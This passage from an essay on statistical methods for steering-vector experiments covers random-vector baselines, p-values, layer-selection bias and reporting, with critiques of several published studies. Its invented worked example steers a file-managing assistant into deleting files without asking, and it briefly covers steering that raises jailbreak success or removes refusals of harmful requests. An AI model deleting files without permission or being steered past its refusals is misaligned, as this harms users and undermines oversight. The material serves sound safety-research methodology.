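A behaviour can also reduce performance by itself, however the experimenter produces it. On the science questions that Srivastav used to test steering towards Chinese, moderate steering lowered accuracy by 11.5 points and produced Chinese reasoning in 98.0 per cent of answers. A written instruction to use Chinese, with no added vector, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and produced Chinese reasoning in 70.5 per cent of answers. If the loss is proportional to the use of Chinese, about 9 of the 11.5 points lost under steering come from working in Chinese and not from damage by the vector.

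### How many random vectors, and how many questions

Suppose a researcher adds one steering vector to every prompt and compares the failure rate with the rates for n random vectors. If the steering vector were no different from the random ones, each of the n + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the highest failure rate. The steering vector would rank first with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest p-value the comparison can give. With three random vectors, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.25, however large the gap in failure rates. With 24, it can be as low as 0.04. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random vectors, and 0.01 requires at least 99. If b of the random vectors have failure rates at least as high as the steering vector's, the p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1).

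A researcher could get a smaller p-value by assuming that random effects follow a normal distribution. If three random vectors give failure rates of 28, 30 and 32 per cent and the tested vector gives 80, this assumption yields a p-value of about 0.001. But three draws are too few to check the assumption. In one test on the team of agents, one of three random vectors probably did nearly all the damage, and a researcher who drew only the other two would have seen almost no spread. If one random direction in ten severely damages a model, the chance of drawing none of these directions is 73 per cent with three draws and 8 per cent with 24.

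Trials of different random vectors on the same question are not necessarily independent, so drawing more vectors cannot replace testing more questions. When Hu and colleagues tested their frozen rule, none of the 108 random edits repaired an answer. These edits came from 27 failures on 21 questions, with four random vectors for each failure. If all 108 trials were independent, the true repair rate would be below 2.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If all the trials on a question always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 21 independent trials, and the limit would be 13 per cent. The correct limit lies between these two figures.

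Hu and colleagues therefore treat questions as the independent units. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the rewordings and random edits of each question together, and recalculate the result 2,000 times. The spread of these results gives the interval. For six comparisons they use 99.17 per cent intervals, and 2,000 repetitions are few for intervals this strict, because only about eight results lie beyond each end.

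A general claim about a steering vector needs both its rank among random vectors and an interval over questions. The rank shows whether the vector is unusual on the prompts tested, and the interval shows how far the result might change on new questions.

An average over questions can also hide opposite effects. A 10-point rise in the failure rate could mean that 10 answers in 100 newly fail, or that 40 newly fail and 30 recover. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) notes that steering that works on average often has little effect on some inputs and the wrong effect on others. Braun also found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions, so their average cosine similarity is worth reporting.

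### Layers and doses chosen for their effect

Suppose a vector has no effect at any of 35 layers, and the measured effect at each layer has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The largest of 35 independent normal errors is on average about 2.1 standard errors above zero, so the best layer will seem to have an effect of about 8 points. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces this false effect but does not remove it.

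Testing the chosen layer on fresh prompts removes this error, but the comparison with random vectors may still be unfair, because real effects also vary between layers and the layer was chosen for the tested vector. The researcher can make the comparison fair by searching the layers for each random vector too, then testing every vector at its own best layer on the fresh prompts. The same applies to doses, and to any choice among several candidate directions. If an optimiser produced the tested vector, the control vectors need to be optimised for the same number of steps towards a different goal.

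Giving the controls the same search can even reduce the number of runs. A researcher who tests 14 layers separately and corrects for the 14 tests needs a p-value of at most 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. That takes at least 279 random vectors at each layer, or 3,906 runs. Comparing the best result for the tested vector with the best for each random vector is a single test, so it needs only 19 random vectors at 14 layers, or 266 runs, plus the final runs if the researcher uses fresh prompts.

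### An invented example, from raw rates to a claim

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant that manages files should ask before it deletes anything. A researcher suspects that urgency makes it delete files without asking, and builds an "urgency" vector from pairs of prompts with and without a deadline. The researcher tries 12 layers on 100 scenarios and chooses layer 14, with a vector 0.3 times as long as the average activation at that layer. The final test uses 200 new scenarios, consisting of 50 situations worded four ways each.

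Without the vector, the assistant deletes files without asking in 8 of the 200 scenarios, or 4 per cent. With the vector, it does so in 92, or 46 per cent, for a raw effect of 42 points. The researcher reads the outputs and finds that 12 of the 92 are garbled text that happens to contain a delete command. Not counting these as failures lowers the rate to 40 per cent. The researcher scores the controls the same way, with 39 vectors of each kind.

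| Condition | Mean rate of deleting without asking | Highest rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 4% | | |
| Urgency vector | 40% | | |
| Isotropic noise, layer 14 | 6% | 11% | 0.025 |
| Random-difference directions, layer 14 | 12% | 27% | 0.025 |
| Unrelated contrast pairs, layer 14 | 18% | 34% | 0.025 |
| Unrelated contrast pairs, each at its own best layer | 24% | 45% | 0.075 |

At layer 14, the urgency vector beats every control, so each p-value is 1/40. Its advantage over the average unrelated vector is 22 points, and resampling the 50 situations gives an interval of 12 to 32. If the four wordings of a situation always behave alike, treating all 200 scenarios as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to 17 to 27.

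In the last row, each unrelated vector is applied at its own best layer, chosen on the first 100 scenarios, and two of the 39 cause at least as many deletions as the urgency vector. That makes the p-value 3/40, so the size of the effect is no longer good evidence that urgency is responsible.

The researcher next tests whether the model uses this direction on ordinary inputs. Adding real deadlines to the 200 scenarios, with no steering, raises the rate from 4 to 15 per cent. When the researcher holds the activation's component along the urgency vector at its average, the rate falls to 6 per cent. When the researcher does the same with each of the 39 unrelated vectors, the rate stays between 12 and 16 per cent.

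The researcher can now defend two claims. Adding the urgency vector at layer 14 makes the assistant delete files without asking in about 40 per cent of new scenarios, though some unrelated vectors can do as much. When real deadlines make the assistant not ask, most of the effect depends on its activation along the same direction. Showing that the vector works because it represents urgency, as originally claimed, would need further tests, such as checking whether it also changes other behaviour that deadlines affect.

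### What to report

Readers can check an experiment like this only if the researchers report:

1. the length of the added vector after rounding, the layer and tokens where they added it, and the activation norm they compared it with (that token's own, or an average over stated tokens and prompts);
2. the effect at every dose they tried, for the controls as well as the tested vector, including doses that broke the output;
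3. the result for each random vector, along with the number of vectors and of independent items;
4. scores on unrelated tasks and the share of garbled, empty or repetitive outputs, again for the controls too;
5. controls that failed, and controls they could not run;
6. the choices they fixed before seeing the test results, and the data they used for the others.

Random vectors can have very different lengths within one paper. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses random vectors of length 1 on one benchmark. If a steering vector had length 20, these would be only a twentieth as long. On another benchmark, a set of mathematics problems in 12 languages, the paper gives the random vectors the same length as each language's steering vector. The steering vectors scored 65.87 on that benchmark and the random ones 62.43. The paper states which lengths it used, so a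 reader can give the second comparison more weight.

Reporting a multiplier is not enough either, because the same multiplier can produce changes of different relative size at different layers and for different vectors. Srivastav compared two ways of finding a language direction, matching the size of the change relative to the activation's norm. One method steered from English to Chinese in 24.5 per cent of cases and the other in 11.2 per cent. Using equal multipliers could have distorted this comparison. The size of change that is safe also depends on the layer. In all 20 combinations of model and steering direction for which Srivastav tested every layer, strong steering late in the network led to breakdown, typically from about three-quarters of the way through.

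For off-target effects, there is published guidance. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five steering methods on three models with 17 datasets. They measure a method's effectiveness on the intended behaviour and its entanglement, the typical size of the changes in everything else:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

where the average runs over the datasets for other behaviours. If four scores change by 6, −8, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 5, whereas the plain average of −0.5 would hide the damage.

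Their results show why a test of general ability is not enough. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent on average, whichever behaviour they steered, so a mathematics test alone would have made the steering look almost harmless. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgments changed much more, by a maximum of over 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5 per cent in the other two models. Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones also helps. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering changed how often jailbreaks succeeded and made models refuse harmless requests more often.

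This guidance covers general damage but not the other rival explanations. Effectiveness and entanglement both compare a steered model with an unsteered one, so a random vector that changed the behaviour would also count as effective. Chance variation also inflates entanglement, because squaring makes every change positive. If a model samples new answers to 100 prompts in each run and passes about half, two runs without steering typically differ by up to 7 points. Testing random vectors of matched length on the same datasets would provide a baseline for both measures.

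Hu and colleagues set a good example in reporting failed tests and the order of their decisions. Their table lists, for each experiment, what they fixed beforehand and what they decided after seeing results. In one experiment, they gave Qwen a hint that its written reasoning did not acknowledge, and tested whether a related change to its activations made the hinted answer more probable on average. The change failed the test they had set in advance. In a later analysis, they correctly predicted whether the change would raise or lower the probability in 73 of 82 cases, and they label this result as found after the fact.

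They also compared changes in two components of an activation difference on MMLU questions, and planned to do the same on ReClor. No ReClor case passed their checks, because some of the changes were too small for bfloat16 to represent accurately. Their rules did not allow a larger dose, so they report the ReClor comparison as unavailable. Recording it as zero would have wrongly implied that they ran the test and found no effect.

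### What disclosure can and cannot repair

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that make Qwen3-4B decline to answer. They studied three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, a question beyond the model's knowledge and a harmful request. Each direction came from 64 contrast pairs of prompts that shared a template but differed in a detail, such as whether a question named a real novel or an invented one. Adding the directions at middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting them made it decline less. Random directions had no clear effect, and Itai et al. conclude that the vector's orientation matters, not just its size.

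They disclose that the random control uses a single generation run, while the main results average three runs with different random seeds. With 128 questions and a rate near 50 per cent, one run has a standard deviation of up to 4.4 percentage points, and the average of three has one of up to 2.6. A single run is therefore precise enough to detect a large effect of the random directions they drew.

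The number of directions is a greater limitation. The paper's notation implies one random direction for each layer and each reason for declining. That gives only three per layer, so the smallest possible p-value at any one layer is 0.25. Two more generation runs with the same directions would not lower it. The results at other layers are somewhat reassuring, since a random direction that greatly changed the model's behaviour would probably have stood out.

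They are equally open about how they chose the vector length and the layer. They focus on vectors of length 16 because these changed behaviour most without breaking many outputs. For the dose curves, they use the layer where adding and subtracting such a vector made the largest difference to the plotted rate. The curves therefore show each direction at its most effective layer, and a fair random control would also use the layer where random directions had the most effect.

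The paper marks the settings in which more than 10 per cent of responses collapsed, for example into repeated tokens. The model that judged the responses checked only whether Qwen had declined, not whether its answers were right or fluent. When Qwen stops declining to answer questions about an invented novel, it may have lost its caution, or it may be too damaged to identify the novel as invented. The paper acknowledges that answer quality was not measured, but this does not help a reader choose between the two explanations.

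The same study includes a more informative comparison than the one with random directions. Itai and colleagues built a second set of directions from separate collections of questions, without shared templates. At the same length, these had consistently smaller effects than the template-based directions. Both sets came from real questions, so neither size nor realism in general easily explains the difference. But Itai and colleagues constructed the test questions by the same method as the stronger set, which may have given it an advantage. Testing both sets on questions written another way would show how much of the difference remains.
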